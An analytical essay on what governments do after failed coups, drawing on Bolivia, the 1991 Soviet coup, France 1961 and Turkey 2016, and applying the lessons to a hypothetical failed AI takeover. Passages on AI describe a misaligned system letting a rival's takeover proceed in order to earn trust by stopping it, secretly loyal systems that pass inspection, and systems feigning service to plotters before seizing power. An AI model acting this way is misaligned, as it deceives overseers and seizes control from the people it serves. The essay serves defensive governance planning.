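On 26 June 2024 General Juan José Zúñiga led troops and armoured vehicles into the main square of La Paz, where they broke down a door of the old presidential palace. They withdrew within hours. During his arrest Zúñiga told reporters that President Luis Arce had asked for the operation to raise his popularity. He later claimed that Arce gave the order at a basketball game three days before the operation, according to eju.tv's *A dos años del 'autogolpe', Zúñiga apunta a Arce y su gabinete* (2026). Arce denied it.

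Los Tiempos' *Gobierno resta validez legal a versión de Zúñiga* (2025) reports Zúñiga's argument that if he had been attempting a real coup, he would have moved before dawn, not at three in the afternoon with only 15 armoured vehicles. Plotters often blunder, so the late start and small force are weak evidence that the coup wasn't real. He also had a strong motive to say that he had obeyed orders, since the government wanted him imprisoned for about 30 years.

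Other evidence suggests a real attempt, but it also came from people with something to gain. Los Tiempos' *Emiten sentencia contra dos excolaboradores de Zúñiga por la asonada militar* (2025) reports that two of Zúñiga's intelligence aides accepted convictions, and that one testified that the other had boasted of becoming a government minister. Both received three-year sentences, which were eligible for suspension. Los Tiempos' *Gobierno buscará que Juan José Zúñiga sea sentenciado a 30 años* (2025) describes a documentary in which the government set out its own case, drawing on about 300 statements and naming a supposed cabinet-in-waiting. Because the government made the film, it could choose which of those statements the public saw.

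On 2 December 2026 a court sentenced Zúñiga to 15 years, acquitted 19 other defendants and told prosecutors to open a case against Arce and several of his officials, according to Los Tiempos' *Arce, Del Castillo, Aguilera y otros también serán investigados por la asonada* (2026). Zúñiga's lawyer called this contradictory, but a general who carries out a president's illegal order can still be guilty of an armed uprising. The order to investigate Arce also doesn't establish that he arranged anything. He had left office by then, and the Senate had already approved a report rejecting his account of a coup, according to Infobae's *Condenaron a 15 años de prisión al ex jefe militar boliviano* (2026). Institutions that had reason to please Arce while he was president may now have reason to blame him.

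In Guinea-Bissau, President Umaro Sissoco Embaló dissolved parliament in December 2023 after alleging a coup attempt. Units of the national guard and the presidential guard had fought in the capital days earlier, so the violence was real. But his opponents controlled parliament, and he gained from closing it whether or not any of them had plotted. In November 2025 army officers announced that they had removed Embaló, shortly before the results of a presidential election were due. Critics called this takeover staged because it stopped a count he might have lost. The interruption also suited any officer who wanted power for himself. Proof of contact between Embaló and the officers before the takeover would be much stronger evidence of staging than the timing is.

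### Preserving, publishing and delaying

These cases suggest a short procedure for a government that says it has survived an attempt.

**Officials should preserve evidence outside the incumbent's control.** They should copy devices, logs and recordings at once and lodge the copies with a court and with lawyers for the accused. They can also publish a hash of each file, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if anyone edits it. A hash cannot show that a file was genuine when officials received it. In Turkey, the files were forged before investigators "found" the disks, so hashes would only have shown that nobody had altered the forgeries since. The forgeries were exposed because people who wanted to find fault with the files examined them.

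The government should publish original orders, times and complete statements, and list what it has withheld and why, so that outsiders with less at stake can test its claims. Rodrik reports that in 2005 a man connected to the Gülen movement gave the American ambassador in Ankara a supposed Turkish coup plan, and that the embassy examined it and found that it was forged.

**Irreversible measures should wait until somebody has checked whether the attempt was real.** A government cannot leave suspects in command of troops for months, but it can suspend them, disarm their units and detain them under a judge's supervision. Dissolving a parliament or permanently dismissing thousands of people can usually wait. The checks need a deadline, because temporary measures can become punishments. Zúñiga, for example, spent two years in jail before his trial began.

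### Custody of evidence after an alleged AI takeover

After an alleged AI takeover attempt, the AI's developer would probably hold most of the evidence. It might exaggerate the event to advertise how capable its systems are, or to win support for rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow. It might also play the event down to avoid lawsuits, lost customers or an order to stop work. A security agency could exaggerate the event to obtain new powers, or play it down if it had approved the system. One organization may have both kinds of motive, so we may not be able to tell from its interests whether it would exaggerate the event or play it down.

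All four explanations could also apply to an AI takeover attempt. A developer might permit an attempt by ignoring warnings because stopping the system would be expensive. It might stage one by instructing a system to seize power in a test and then presenting the result as unprompted. It could invent one just by altering logs. Investigators would therefore need the instructions and test settings as well as the record of what the system did.

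Developers could prepare by sending hashes of their logs to an outside body while their systems run, before anyone knows which logs will matter. This would expose later editing, but it would not reveal whether records were false from the start or whether the developer failed to keep some. Cloud companies, network operators and the organizations that the system attacked would have their own records. Investigators should secure these quickly, because operators often delete routine logs. Handing everything to a government agency would not be enough, since in Turkey the police had custody of much of the forged evidence.

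Some logs would contain private data or reveal weaknesses that other attackers could use, so the developer could not publish everything. It could give full access to several outside examiners, including one its critics chose, and let them report what they had been unable to see. It could disconnect the system immediately, but deleting every copy would destroy evidence, so investigators would need a sealed copy kept offline. Permanent powers for an agency and permanent bans on rivals' systems should wait for the examiners' findings, even if the developer insists that its own account is conclusive.

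## Holding authority after the attempt: the Soviet Union in August 1991

Somebody has to govern while investigators work out what happened, but the government that the plotters attacked may not be the one that does. Gaddafi and Moi became more powerful after surviving coup attempts. Mikhail Gorbachev, the president of the Soviet Union, survived one in August 1991, but by the end of the year the country had broken up and he was out of office.

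### Three days in August

The Soviet Union consisted of fifteen republics, of which Russia was by far the largest. By 1990 most of the republics had their own presidents, foreign ministers and more or less democratically elected parliaments (Plokhy, *The Last Empire*, 2014). Gorbachev had negotiated a new Union Treaty that would move power from Moscow to the republics but keep a common president, foreign policy and army. Of the nine republics still taking part, all but Ukraine had approved it, with conditions. The first signing was due on 20 August.

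The plotters acted to prevent it. On 18 August they cut the telephone lines to Gorbachev's holiday home in Crimea and his link to the nuclear command system. A delegation demanded that he declare a state of emergency or hand power to his vice-president. He refused, and the KGB, the Soviet security service, kept him there. The next morning an eight-man emergency committee announced that he was ill and that it had taken over. Its members, listed in Siegelbaum's *The August Coup*, included the vice-president, the prime minister, the defence and interior ministers, the head of the KGB and the arms industry's main representative in the leadership. Gorbachev had appointed several of them.

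The committee failed to arrest Boris Yeltsin, whom Russian voters had elected president of their republic two months earlier. He reached the White House, the Russian parliament building, climbed onto an armoured vehicle in front of television cameras and called on people to resist. Large crowds surrounded the building. The committee already had tanks in Moscow, but they never attacked, and by 21 August the committee had given up.

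Accounts differ on why the troops held back. Savranskaya's *The August 1991 Coup in Moscow, 20 Years Later* (2011) says that key units disobeyed orders and sided with the democrats. The Moscow Times' *The Military's Role in Defeating the Coup* (2011) also describes a refusal, but attributes it partly to the plotters' unwillingness to put their orders in writing. Commanders suspected that the army would again take the blame for any bloodshed.

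*The Russian Military's Role in Politics* (Brusstar and Jones, Institute for National Strategic Studies, 1995) gives a less heroic account. Commanders brought their tanks into Moscow when told to, and nobody refused when senior officers met on 20 August to plan an assault on the White House. Several of these officers privately promised Yeltsin that they would defy an order to attack, but the order never came. Only a few soldiers had changed sides by the time the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, heard that night how large the crowds were and told the troops to halt.

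This version seems more reliable because it rests partly on admissions that reflected badly on the officers. Pavel Grachev, who commanded the airborne forces, testified that he had helped to prepare the state of emergency and had doubts about the assault but kept quiet. He had also been negotiating with Yeltsin, and he later became Russia's defence minister. The coup therefore failed because of large crowds, hesitant officers and Gorbachev's refusal to cooperate. But the public had watched Yeltsin defy the coup, and he received most of the credit.

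### Four months to dissolution

On 23 August Yeltsin confronted Gorbachev in the Russian parliament, where deputies who had demanded Gorbachev's return taunted him. Yeltsin suspended the Communist Party in Russia and banned it in November. Gorbachev resigned as the party's general secretary. The National Security Archive (2021) describes how the central Soviet institutions then broke up. The Congress of People's Deputies disbanded itself in early September, and the KGB was split into three agencies.

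Ukraine's parliament declared independence on 24 August and called a referendum for 1 December. Before the vote, it passed laws creating a Ukrainian army, border service and customs service. The leaders of the republics feared a more assertive Russia, under Yeltsin or a future hardliner. Many were also Communist officials who needed a new basis for their power. Leonid Kravchuk, the speaker of Ukraine's parliament, had been the Ukrainian Communist Party's head of ideology. The Helsinki Commission's *The December 1, 1991 Referendum/Presidential Election in Ukraine* (1992) quotes a rival candidate, a former political prisoner, who said that their programmes hardly differed except that his was thirty years old and Kravchuk's was three months old.

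For a few weeks Gorbachev seemed to be regaining authority. On 11 October Yeltsin and Kravchuk told a council of the republics' leaders that they would sign a new treaty. But on 28 October Yeltsin asked the Russian parliament for emergency powers to carry out economic reforms that the other republics had not agreed to. He also announced deep cuts in Russia's funding of the central ministries, including a 90 per cent cut for the Foreign Ministry. President George H. W. Bush assured Gorbachev at a summit in Madrid that the United States supported him personally, but foreign support could not make the republics fund or obey his government.

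On 1 December, 84 per cent of Ukraine's eligible voters took part in the referendum, and more than 90 per cent of them chose independence. A week later the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus signed an agreement dissolving the Soviet Union. Yeltsin telephoned Bush with the news before Gorbachev had heard it. Gorbachev resigned on 25 December.

### How authority moved

John Dunlop argues in *The August 1991 Coup and Its Impact on Soviet Politics* that the dissolution followed directly from changes that the failed coup set in motion. The institutions that might ordinarily have held the country together (the party apparatus, the secret police, the defence ministry, the arms industry and the state administration) had all compromised themselves by taking part. The committee's members led most of the organizations that Gorbachev would have needed to enforce a new treaty. Three days after the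 coup collapsed, Foye (1991) judged in *A Lesson in Ineptitude* that its failure had destroyed the Soviet right as a political force, at least for the time being.

Gorbachev was the coup's victim, but he had appointed many of its leaders to their posts, and he was out of sight while others opposed them. This may explain why he did not gain power after the coup failed, although dictators usually do. The coup's leaders had lost to Yeltsin, who had his own parliament and his own plans.

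The army did not save the union either. Taylor (2010), in *Gorbachev, Perestroika, and the Collapse of the Soviet Union, 1985–1991*, calls this perhaps the most baffling part of the collapse. His earlier article *Russia's Passive Army* (2001) uses the term "military arbitration" for cases where rival groups claim to hold legitimate power and the army has to decide whose orders to obey. Taylor attributes the army's restraint in the 1990s mainly to officers' belief that they should not choose the country's rulers, and he notes that a failed coup can strengthen such a belief.

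By the autumn of 1991 the republics were competing with Moscow for soldiers' loyalty. On 4 November the new defence minister, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, pleaded with the republics' leaders not to divide the armed forces. Several republics were refusing to supply conscripts at the time. *Military Defection During the Collapse of the Soviet Union* compares all fifteen republics and finds that subordinates defected in thirteen, but commanders in only three.

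Control of nuclear weapons was also in doubt. More than 3,000 strategic warheads were in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. On 2 September the American senator Sam Nunn asked Gorbachev whether he had kept control of the arsenal during his detention. Gorbachev replied, "Absolutely." According to the National Security Archive, this answer did not reassure Nunn, who went home and began work on the programme through which the United States later helped remove the weapons from those republics.

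### Whether the union was already failing

The rival view is that the coup only hastened a Soviet collapse that was already coming. Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia and Armenia had declared the restoration of their independence in 1990. That July, Ukraine had declared sovereignty, a claim to run its own affairs that fell short of independence. According to IERES's *Soviet Dissolution 30 Years Later*, most republics had stopped financing the central government before the coup, which was printing money to cover its costs. Even the treaty that the plotters wanted to stop would have left Moscow much weaker.

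There is good evidence that the union was in decline, but not that it had to disappear in 1991. In a referendum that March, about 78 per cent of voters in the republics that took part wanted to keep a reformed union, though six republics boycotted the vote. In early August, a smaller and looser union still looked achievable. After the coup, the officials most willing to enforce one were in prison, dead or in disgrace, and Ukraine had scheduled a vote on leaving.

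Scholars also disagree about how much the fall of the Communist Party mattered. Hahn (2015), in *Perestroika's Demise*, argues that party and state were so intertwined that the overthrow of the regime in August undid the state as well. Plokhy replies that by August the party could not even hold itself together, so its removal did not automatically end the union. In his view, the weakened union survived for another four months and ended because the Russian and Ukrainian elites failed to agree on a common state.

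The promises of 11 October support Plokhy. If the coup had settled everything, Gorbachev would have had no treaty left to negotiate. The failed coup therefore seems to have determined who would decide the union's future, and their later choices determined the result. Dunlop's mechanism also depended on conditions that predated the coup. Yeltsin could take over central institutions because he already had an elected office, a parliament and a growing share of the revenue. Without such a rival, the failed coup might have discredited the same ministries and left Gorbachev in charge of rebuilding them.

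### The Kornilov affair of 1917

Siegelbaum compares August 1991 with an earlier failed coup in Russia. He argues that in both cases, whoever could more persuasively claim to have put down the coup benefited, rather than the existing government. In September 1917 General Lavr Kornilov, the army's commander-in-chief, sent troops towards Petrograd, then the capital. Alexander Kerensky, who led the Provisional Government, asked the Petrograd Soviet, a council of workers' and soldiers' deputies, for help. Its most effective organizers were the Bolsheviks, whom Kerensky had been trying to suppress since an uprising in July. The authorities released Bolshevik prisoners, including Leon Trotsky, and armed the party's followers. Railway workers obstructed Kornilov's trains, agitators persuaded his soldiers to desert, and the advance stopped before reaching the city.

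The Bolsheviks kept the weapons Kerensky had given them and used them to overthrow him less than two months later. He had also arrested prominent generals, angered much of the officer corps and lost the army's trust, so few soldiers came when he asked the army to defend him.

Kerensky strengthened his rivals by his own decisions, whereas Gorbachev was under guard and could not choose his defenders. The Bolsheviks took power by force, while Yeltsin used decrees, budgets and an agreement with other elected leaders. Historians also dispute whether Kornilov attempted a coup at all. He may have believed that the Bolsheviks had already seized Petrograd, and some historians think that Kerensky set a trap for him. If Kornilov did not attempt a coup, authority can pass to a supposed rescuer even when the danger was a misunderstanding.

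Two Russian cases are too few to show how often rescuers take authority from the governments they save, and other cases turned out differently. Protesters and foreign governments did much to save Burkina Faso's transitional government in 2015, but neither took its place. East German advisers helped Gaddafi crush a revolt in 1980 without becoming his rivals. Authority seems most likely to shift to a rescuer that wants to govern, already has an organization capable of governing, and has saved a government with little support of its own.

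### Who might gain after a failed AI takeover

If a company, an army, a foreign state or another AI system stopped an AI takeover, the hostile system's developer, the regulator that approved it and any ministry that had relied on it could all lose public trust at once, as the Soviet ministries did. A company that stopped the takeover could then gain authority without seeking office. If only its engineers could tell whether the hostile system was gone, ministers would have to rely on their judgment about which networks to shut down and when to reconnect them. A foreign state that supplied the means to remove the system might attach conditions to its help, or keep the access to power grids and military networks that it had needed for the rescue.

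An AI system that defeated another would pose the hardest version of the problem. Officials would probably have rushed to give it passwords, computing power and control of equipment, much as Kerensky gave the Bolsheviks rifles. People might hesitate to take these back from a system that had just saved them, especially if they feared a second attack. A misaligned system could let a rival's attempt go ahead so that it could earn people's trust by stopping it.

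A government with a recent election behind it and secure tax revenue would be in a much stronger position than Gorbachev, whom the Congress had elected without a popular vote. Few companies could replace such a government outright. It is more likely that elected officials would keep their titles while becoming dependent on someone else's systems and advice. To keep lawful control in the first days, a government would need:

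- a known line of succession, and a deputy kept away from the leader, so that isolating one person does not leave the office empty;
- a way to speak to the public and to its own forces that does not run through the compromised systems, and that people can check against faked voices or video;
- orders in writing from a named official with the legal power to give them, so that soldiers and network operators can tell whom to obey;
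- people who can confirm directly who controls nuclear weapons, power grids and large computing centres, without relying on the leader's assurance;
- acting heads for the compromised agencies, chosen in advance from outside their leadership, because someone still has to guard the borders and pay salaries;
- engineers of its own, or from several competing organizations, who can test what the rescuer tells it;
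- a written agreement with every rescuer that lists the weapons, data and access it receives, and sets the date on which it must give them back;
- an early sitting of parliament, in public, at which ministers explain who did what and ask for any further authority they need.

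## Taking emergency powers and giving them back

Governments that survive an attempt to overthrow them often claim powers they don't have under ordinary law. *Securing Democracy?* (Khakee) describes emergency powers as extraordinary powers beyond a government's normal constitutional role. They usually let a president or cabinet make law without parliament, detain people for longer before they see a judge, and restrict movement, assembly or the press. About 70 per cent of countries had constitutional provisions for emergency powers at the end of the Second World War. *Contracting for Catastrophe* (Voigt, 2021) puts the share since 2000 at about 90 per cent.

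The usual justification for emergency powers is speed, since a government may have to disarm a mutinous regiment before parliament can meet. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021) add in *Emergencies* that emergency measures in ordinary statutes tend to become permanent, whereas putting them in a constitution gives some assurance that they will end.

### The terms that limit an emergency

How much power an emergency law gives a leader depends first on who can declare an emergency and who can extend it. A leader who can do both alone decides for himself whether he needs the powers. The law must also specify when the powers lapse. Constitutions spell out how an emergency begins but not how it ends, according to *Permanent Emergency*. In March 2020, for example, the Hungarian parliament let Viktor Orbán rule by decree indefinitely because of the pandemic, as the Varieties of Democracy Institute's *Pandemic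 Backsliding* reported.

Courts may be able to review the declaration of emergency, the measures that follow, both or neither. Some rights may also stay in force whatever happens. The European Convention on Human Rights lets a state restrict assembly in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but it never permits torture.

A parliament's right to end an emergency is useful only if its members can meet. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk-yeol of South Korea declared martial law, banned political activity and sent troops to seize the National Assembly. Enough members got inside to vote the decree down, and the constitution required Yoon to comply. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* attributes the outcome to public mobilization, the work of parliamentary staff and some hesitation among the security forces.

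### France in 1961 and Turkey from 2016

In April 1961 four retired French generals seized Algiers with paratroopers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from negotiating Algerian independence. De Gaulle took emergency powers under Article 16 of the constitution on 23 April, and the putsch collapsed within days. Turkey's government declared a state of emergency on 20 July 2016, five days after a failed attempt to overthrow President Erdoğan.

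| Term | France, 1961 | Turkey, 2016–18 |
|---|---|---|
| Who declared it | The president, after consulting the prime minister, the heads of both houses and the Constitutional Council | The cabinet under the president, with parliament's approval |
| Who extended it | Nobody had to | Parliament, seven times |
| When it lapsed | When the president chose | After three months, unless parliament renewed it |
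| What courts could review | Minor measures, but not the decision to invoke Article 16 or measures that would normally need a statute | Not the decree laws, by the Constitutional Court's own ruling |
| What stayed protected | Parliament's right to sit; Article 16 lists no protected rights | Life, bodily integrity, freedom of conscience, the presumption of innocence and the ban on retroactive punishment |

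Turkey's terms were stricter on paper in most respects, yet its emergency lasted almost five times as long.

Article 16 requires both a grave and immediate threat and an interruption in the regular functioning of the constitutional authorities. The second condition was doubtful because Parliament and the cabinet were still working in Paris, but the Constitutional Council accepted that it was met. De Gaulle then lengthened detention without charge, set up special military courts, and removed officers and officials. He kept the powers until 29 September, five months after the putsch collapsed, and extended some of the measures into July 1962.

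His defenders could point out that the OAS, a secret army formed by diehard officers and settlers, was still carrying out bombings. But the powers also affected disputes unrelated to Algeria. When deputies tried in September to censure the government over its farm policy, the president of the National Assembly ruled that they could not do so while Article 16 was in force.

De Gaulle strengthened the presidency only after he had given up the emergency powers. In October 1962 he put direct election of the president to a referendum, using a procedure that many lawyers considered unconstitutional. The Assembly brought down his government in protest, and he dissolved it and won the election that followed. Deputies could not have opposed him this way a year earlier, under the emergency powers. In 2008 France amended Article 16 so that the Constitutional Council can examine whether the conditions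 for using it still hold, after 30 days if members of parliament ask and after 60 days on its own initiative.

Turkey changed its constitution during the emergency. The cabinet could issue decree laws, which took effect immediately and went to parliament afterwards. More than thirty of them dismissed public employees, closed media outlets and associations, and changed ordinary law. The constitution limited such decrees to what the emergency required, but one let the president choose university rectors and another dealt with winter tyres. In October 2016 the Constitutional Court held that it could not review the emergency decrees. Parliament later turned them into ordinary statutes, which the court could review but which would not lapse when the emergency ended.

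On 16 April 2017 Turkish voters approved eighteen constitutional amendments with 51.4 per cent of the vote. The Israel Democracy Institute notes that political activity was restricted and public debate limited at the time. The amendments abolished the office of prime minister, gave the president command of the executive and let him issue decrees in normal times, provided they do not contradict a statute. They also let him declare an emergency himself, subject to parliament's approval. One change made the rules stricter: emergency decrees now lapse if parliament does not approve them within three months. Erdoğan won the presidential election of June 2018 and took up the new powers while the emergency was still in force.

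The emergency ended that July, but within a week parliament passed Law 7145, which kept several of its measures. Governors could bar people from entering or leaving an area for up to 15 days. Police could hold some terrorism suspects without charge for up to 12 days, and ministries could keep dismissing staff over alleged links to terrorist groups. Parliament limited the detention and dismissal powers to three years, then extended them when the limit ran out.

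The presidential system is still in force in 2026, and V-Dem no longer classifies Turkey as a democracy. In May 2023 Erdoğan won another term, which runs until 2028. He can stand again only if parliament calls an early election or the constitution changes, and in May 2025 he appointed a team of lawyers to work on a new constitution. His strongest rival, the Istanbul mayor Ekrem İmamoğlu, has been in jail since March 2025 and went on trial for corruption a year later. Courts offer less protection than the constitution suggests. In 2023 the Court of Cassation refused to obey a Constitutional Court ruling that would have freed an elected member of parliament.

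Turkey's parliament had to approve every extension, but the governing party and its allies had the votes, so the requirement did little to limit the emergency. De Gaulle faced no such requirement but stopped using his emergency powers anyway. The terms of an emergency law matter less when one party controls the body that should enforce them, and other countries cannot copy a leader's restraint.

### Emergencies and democratic decline across countries

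Two cases cannot show what usually happens. Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, followed 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This is a relative increase, so if two in a hundred democracies began to erode in an ordinary year, three and a half in a hundred would do so in a year under an emergency.

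The estimate depends on how the model is built. An earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the increase at 59 per cent. Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019) describes that version. The researchers took 54 cases of substantial erosion or breakdown from V-Dem, which relies on the judgments of more than 3,000 experts, and allowed for economic development, inequality and other factors. When erosion coincided with an emergency, democracy collapsed in 86 per cent of cases. This figure alone does not show that emergencies make erosion more likely to end in collapse, because that would require the equivalent figure for erosion in normal times.

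There is less evidence on coups specifically. *States of Emergency after Domestic Turmoil* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) finds that a coup followed by a state of emergency further reduces civil liberties. But the analysis covers successful coups as well as failed ones, and new military rulers might have restricted liberties even without a state of emergency.

Many countries give emergency powers back. *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024), a study of 850 emergencies, found that a fair share of countries quickly returned to their earlier protection of civil liberties. The return took longer where the constitution gave the executive more emergency power, and some countries may never have returned.

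Governments also break the rules, whether by declaring an emergency improperly, exceeding their powers during it or extending it past the legal limit. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (2022), Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali judged 115 of 853 emergencies unlawful, or about one in seven. Bjørnskov and Voigt's book *State of Emergency* (2024) reports that autocracies were more likely to break the rules, and that emergencies after political turmoil were more often unlawful than those after natural disasters.

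Unlawful emergencies were also more likely where a second chamber of parliament had to approve the declaration. This may be because a stricter law is easier to break, or because leaders who expect a refusal do not ask for approval. During the pandemic, unlawful emergencies were more common among democracies, and *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that countries with a better rule of law had a higher risk of them. More legal requirements therefore do not guarantee that a frightened government will follow them.

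### Whether emergencies cause the decline

Democratic decline could be associated with emergencies because emergencies cause it, or because leaders who already want to weaken democracy declare more of them. The second explanation could account for the whole association. Suppose that one leader in ten is a would-be autocrat, who declares an emergency in 30 per cent of years and has a 10 per cent chance of eroding democracy in any year. Other leaders declare one in 10 per cent of years and have a 1 per cent chance of eroding democracy. Erosion would then be almost 90 per cent more likely in emergency years than in other years, even if emergencies had no effect. Economic trouble may also contribute to the association, because it can weaken a democracy and, as Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018) found in *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, makes emergencies over political turmoil more likely.

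Natural disasters offer a partial test, because leaders cannot cause them. Peltz's *The abuse of emergency provisions* studied consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018 and found that emergencies declared over domestic man-made events were associated with democratic decline, but those declared over natural disasters were not. Emergency powers therefore do not seem to damage democracy by themselves. Turkey's emergency after the earthquakes of February 2023 fits this pattern. Erdoğan declared it for three months in ten provinces, and it ended on time.

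Peltz's contrast has two possible explanations. Leaders may declare political emergencies when they already intend to attack their opponents, or emergency powers may do more harm when the government can describe its opponents as the threat. If the second explanation is right, emergency powers are especially dangerous after a failed coup.

In *Emergencies*, Bjørnskov and Voigt used natural disasters to test whether emergency powers save lives. They covered up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011 and scored each constitution from 0 to 1 by how much power it gives the government in an emergency, such as the power to dissolve parliament, suspend rights, seize property or censor the press. They controlled for the number of people each disaster affected, national income, population and type of government. In their main estimate, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with about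 16 per cent more deaths. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of this association.

Bjørnskov and Voigt suspect that governments use disasters as a pretext to extend their power. But the pattern was the same whether or not the government declared an emergency, which is hard to explain if the powers themselves caused deaths. Countries with permissive constitutions may instead have governments that respond badly to disasters. The study doesn't prove that broad powers cause deaths, though it gives little support to the claim that they save lives.

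The Israel Democracy Institute's comparison of Turkey, Hungary, Venezuela, India and South Korea cannot settle the question of cause either, because it covers only countries where democracy had already declined. Its account of Turkey shows that Erdoğan was weakening courts and the press well before 2016. Even so, the emergency probably made a difference. A swing of less than one and a half percentage points would have defeated the 2017 constitutional amendments, so restrictions on the campaign could have decided the result even if they changed few votes.

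### Emergency powers over AI

After a failed AI takeover, a state might seize data centres, order AI models offline or place developers under government command. Any of these might be necessary, for example if a company refused to switch off machines that the hostile system was still using. The terms that limit emergency powers after a coup would apply too, but some would be harder to set.

Deciding when the powers should end would be the hardest part. Everyone could see that the Algiers putsch was over when the generals surrendered or fled, but copies of an AI system might survive on machines that nobody has searched, and investigators could never prove that none did. A law that kept the powers in force until the threat had passed might make them permanent. A fixed end date would be safer, since parliament could renew the powers if investigators found another copy. To stop a loyal majority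 from renewing them indefinitely, the law could require a larger majority for each renewal, as the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman has proposed for emergencies after terrorist attacks. This would let a minority end powers that were still needed, which may be an acceptable risk after the first few months.

A court reviewing these orders would need independent experts with access to the systems, because otherwise only the government and the developer could check the technical claims. Rights would also need specific protection. Data centres hold medical records, private messages and people's conversations with AI systems, so the power to seize machines should not include the power to read what is on them. An order that takes networks offline could silence journalists and opposition parties.

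The three powers differ in what they give the official who uses them. Switching off a model gives him no new capability, although switching off every model but one would greatly strengthen whoever controlled the remaining one. Seizing a data centre gives him computing power. Command over a developer gives him the models, the engineers who can modify them and the means to train new ones.

### How emergency powers could lead to a human coup

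Command over developers is dangerous for reasons given in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by the research organization Forethought of how a few people could use advanced AI to seize a state. Even dictators have always depended on soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate, as some commanders in Moscow were preparing to do in 1991. Forethought argues that AI could remove this obstacle in three ways. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leaders. Someone could build secretly loyal systems that pass inspection and later help with a coup. Or a few people could gain exclusive access to systems better than any human expert at cyber attacks, weapons design and political strategy.

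The first two depend on governments and armies already using AI in important roles, but exclusive access does not, so it could arise earlier. It would also make the other two easier to achieve, because someone with sole access to the best systems could use them to plant loyalties that nobody else could detect.

Forethought warns that executives or officials may demand exclusive access to AI models for security reasons. A failed AI takeover would make that demand unusually persuasive. A government might order most models offline, keep one running to search for surviving copies of the hostile system, and restrict its use to a dozen officials with security clearance. Each decision could be reasonable, but together they would give a dozen people the exclusive access that Forethought warns about and shut down the rival models that might have exposed any misuse.

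The same arrangement could also help another AI takeover. Forethought points out that people might attempt a coup with misaligned systems that only pretended to serve them, and that those systems might later take power for themselves. Officials would run this risk if they commandeered a model from the same family as the one that attempted the takeover.

One argument for central control is that a government can guard one site more easily than twenty, and wide access gives a hostile system more openings. Forethought accepts a single centralized project if it is necessary to reduce other risks, but recommends protecting any such project against coups. Its other proposals include giving several independent parties access to the most capable systems, buying military AI from more than one supplier, and ensuring that no one person directs enough military AI to stage a coup. Outsiders could use a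 model on guarded machines without receiving a copy, so wider access need not make the model much easier to steal.

Forethought's argument rests on scenarios involving AI systems more capable than any that existed when it was published, so it can't be used to estimate how likely such a coup is. Forethought also concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards while seizing power. This is a reason to pass safeguards before an emergency, when nobody yet knows who will hold emergency powers.

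### A checklist for an emergency law

- Does the law define an AI takeover attempt narrowly enough to exclude malfunctions, human crimes and unauthorized actions with limited aims?
- Must someone other than the official who will use the powers confirm the emergency within days?
- Do the powers end on a fixed date, and does each renewal need fresh evidence and a larger majority?
- Can parliament end the emergency at any time, and can it meet if its building or networks are out of use?
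- Can a court with its own technical experts review both the declaration and individual orders?
- Does the law protect elections, access to a judge, the press and the privacy of seized data?
- Does it forbid constitutional amendments and referendums on them until the emergency is over?
- Does it treat the power to stop or seize an AI system separately from the power to use it?
- Do parliament's auditors and at least one other independent body have access to every advanced system that the government keeps running, with records that officials cannot alter?
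- Do all decrees lapse with the emergency, and must the government then return what it seized, delete its copies of models and data, and publish an account of how it used its powers?

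## Deciding how many people to purge: Turkey after 2016 and other cases

A government that has defeated a coup attempt knows some of the participants, because it caught them with their troops or heard them on the radio, but it has to guess at the rest. An officer who promised to help and then stayed at home looks the same as one who never heard of the plot, and both will now profess loyalty. The government can limit the purge to people it can prove took part, which leaves an unknown number of conspirators in office. Or it can carry out a network-wide purge, removing people for their ties to a suspect group without proof that each took part, and lose many innocent employees.

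Easton and Siverson found that dictators who purged harshly stayed in power longer. But we can't tell from a leader's time in office how many of the people he removed were guilty, or how well the state worked without them.

### Whom dictators remove

Cabinet ministers provide good evidence on who loses office because their names and posts are public. *The Morning After* (Bokobza, Krishnarajan and colleagues, 2022) tracks more than 23,000 of them in 115 autocracies from 1967 to 2016. In the year after a failed coup, dictators replaced an extra 8 to 11 per cent of the cabinet compared with years without a coup attempt. In a cabinet of 25, that is two or three more ministers.

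The extra risk fell mainly on vice-presidents, deputy prime ministers and ministers responsible for defence or diplomacy, especially if they were new to the post or did not belong to the dictator's party. A loyal veteran with a minor portfolio was no more likely to lose his job than in an ordinary year. Dictators therefore seem to consider the threat a minister could pose as well as what he has done. The data do not identify the plotters, so some of the ministers who left may have been guilty, and others may have been removed for failing to see the coup coming.

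*Replication of The Morning After* (Oswald, Walterskirchen and colleagues, 2023) obtained identical results from the original data and then tried other methods. The findings held under most of these, including a model designed for shares between 0 and 1. But when measures of coup-proofing, such as the number of paramilitary units, were added to the model with the most control variables, the effect of a failed coup on the cabinet was no longer statistically significant. That model may understate the effect, because leaders often set up such units in response to a failed coup, so controlling for them would hide part of what the coup caused.

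The replicators also replaced actual coup attempts with each country's estimated risk of one. The link with purges then disappeared when they compared each leader only with himself. This only slightly weakens the original finding, because living under a high risk of a coup is different from having just survived one.

### When a dictator dares to purge

Dictators often purge their armies, with or without a coup attempt. The *Purging Militaries* dataset lists 1,007 military purges under 566 authoritarian leaders between 1965 and 2005. In most regions, an autocracy had about a one-in-four chance of at least one purge in any given year.

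Some of these leaders misjudged the danger. President Obote of Uganda tried to undermine his army commander, Idi Amin, who kept the support of most of the army and overthrew him in 1971. In Pakistan in 1999, the army removed Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif hours after he dismissed its chief, Pervez Musharraf.

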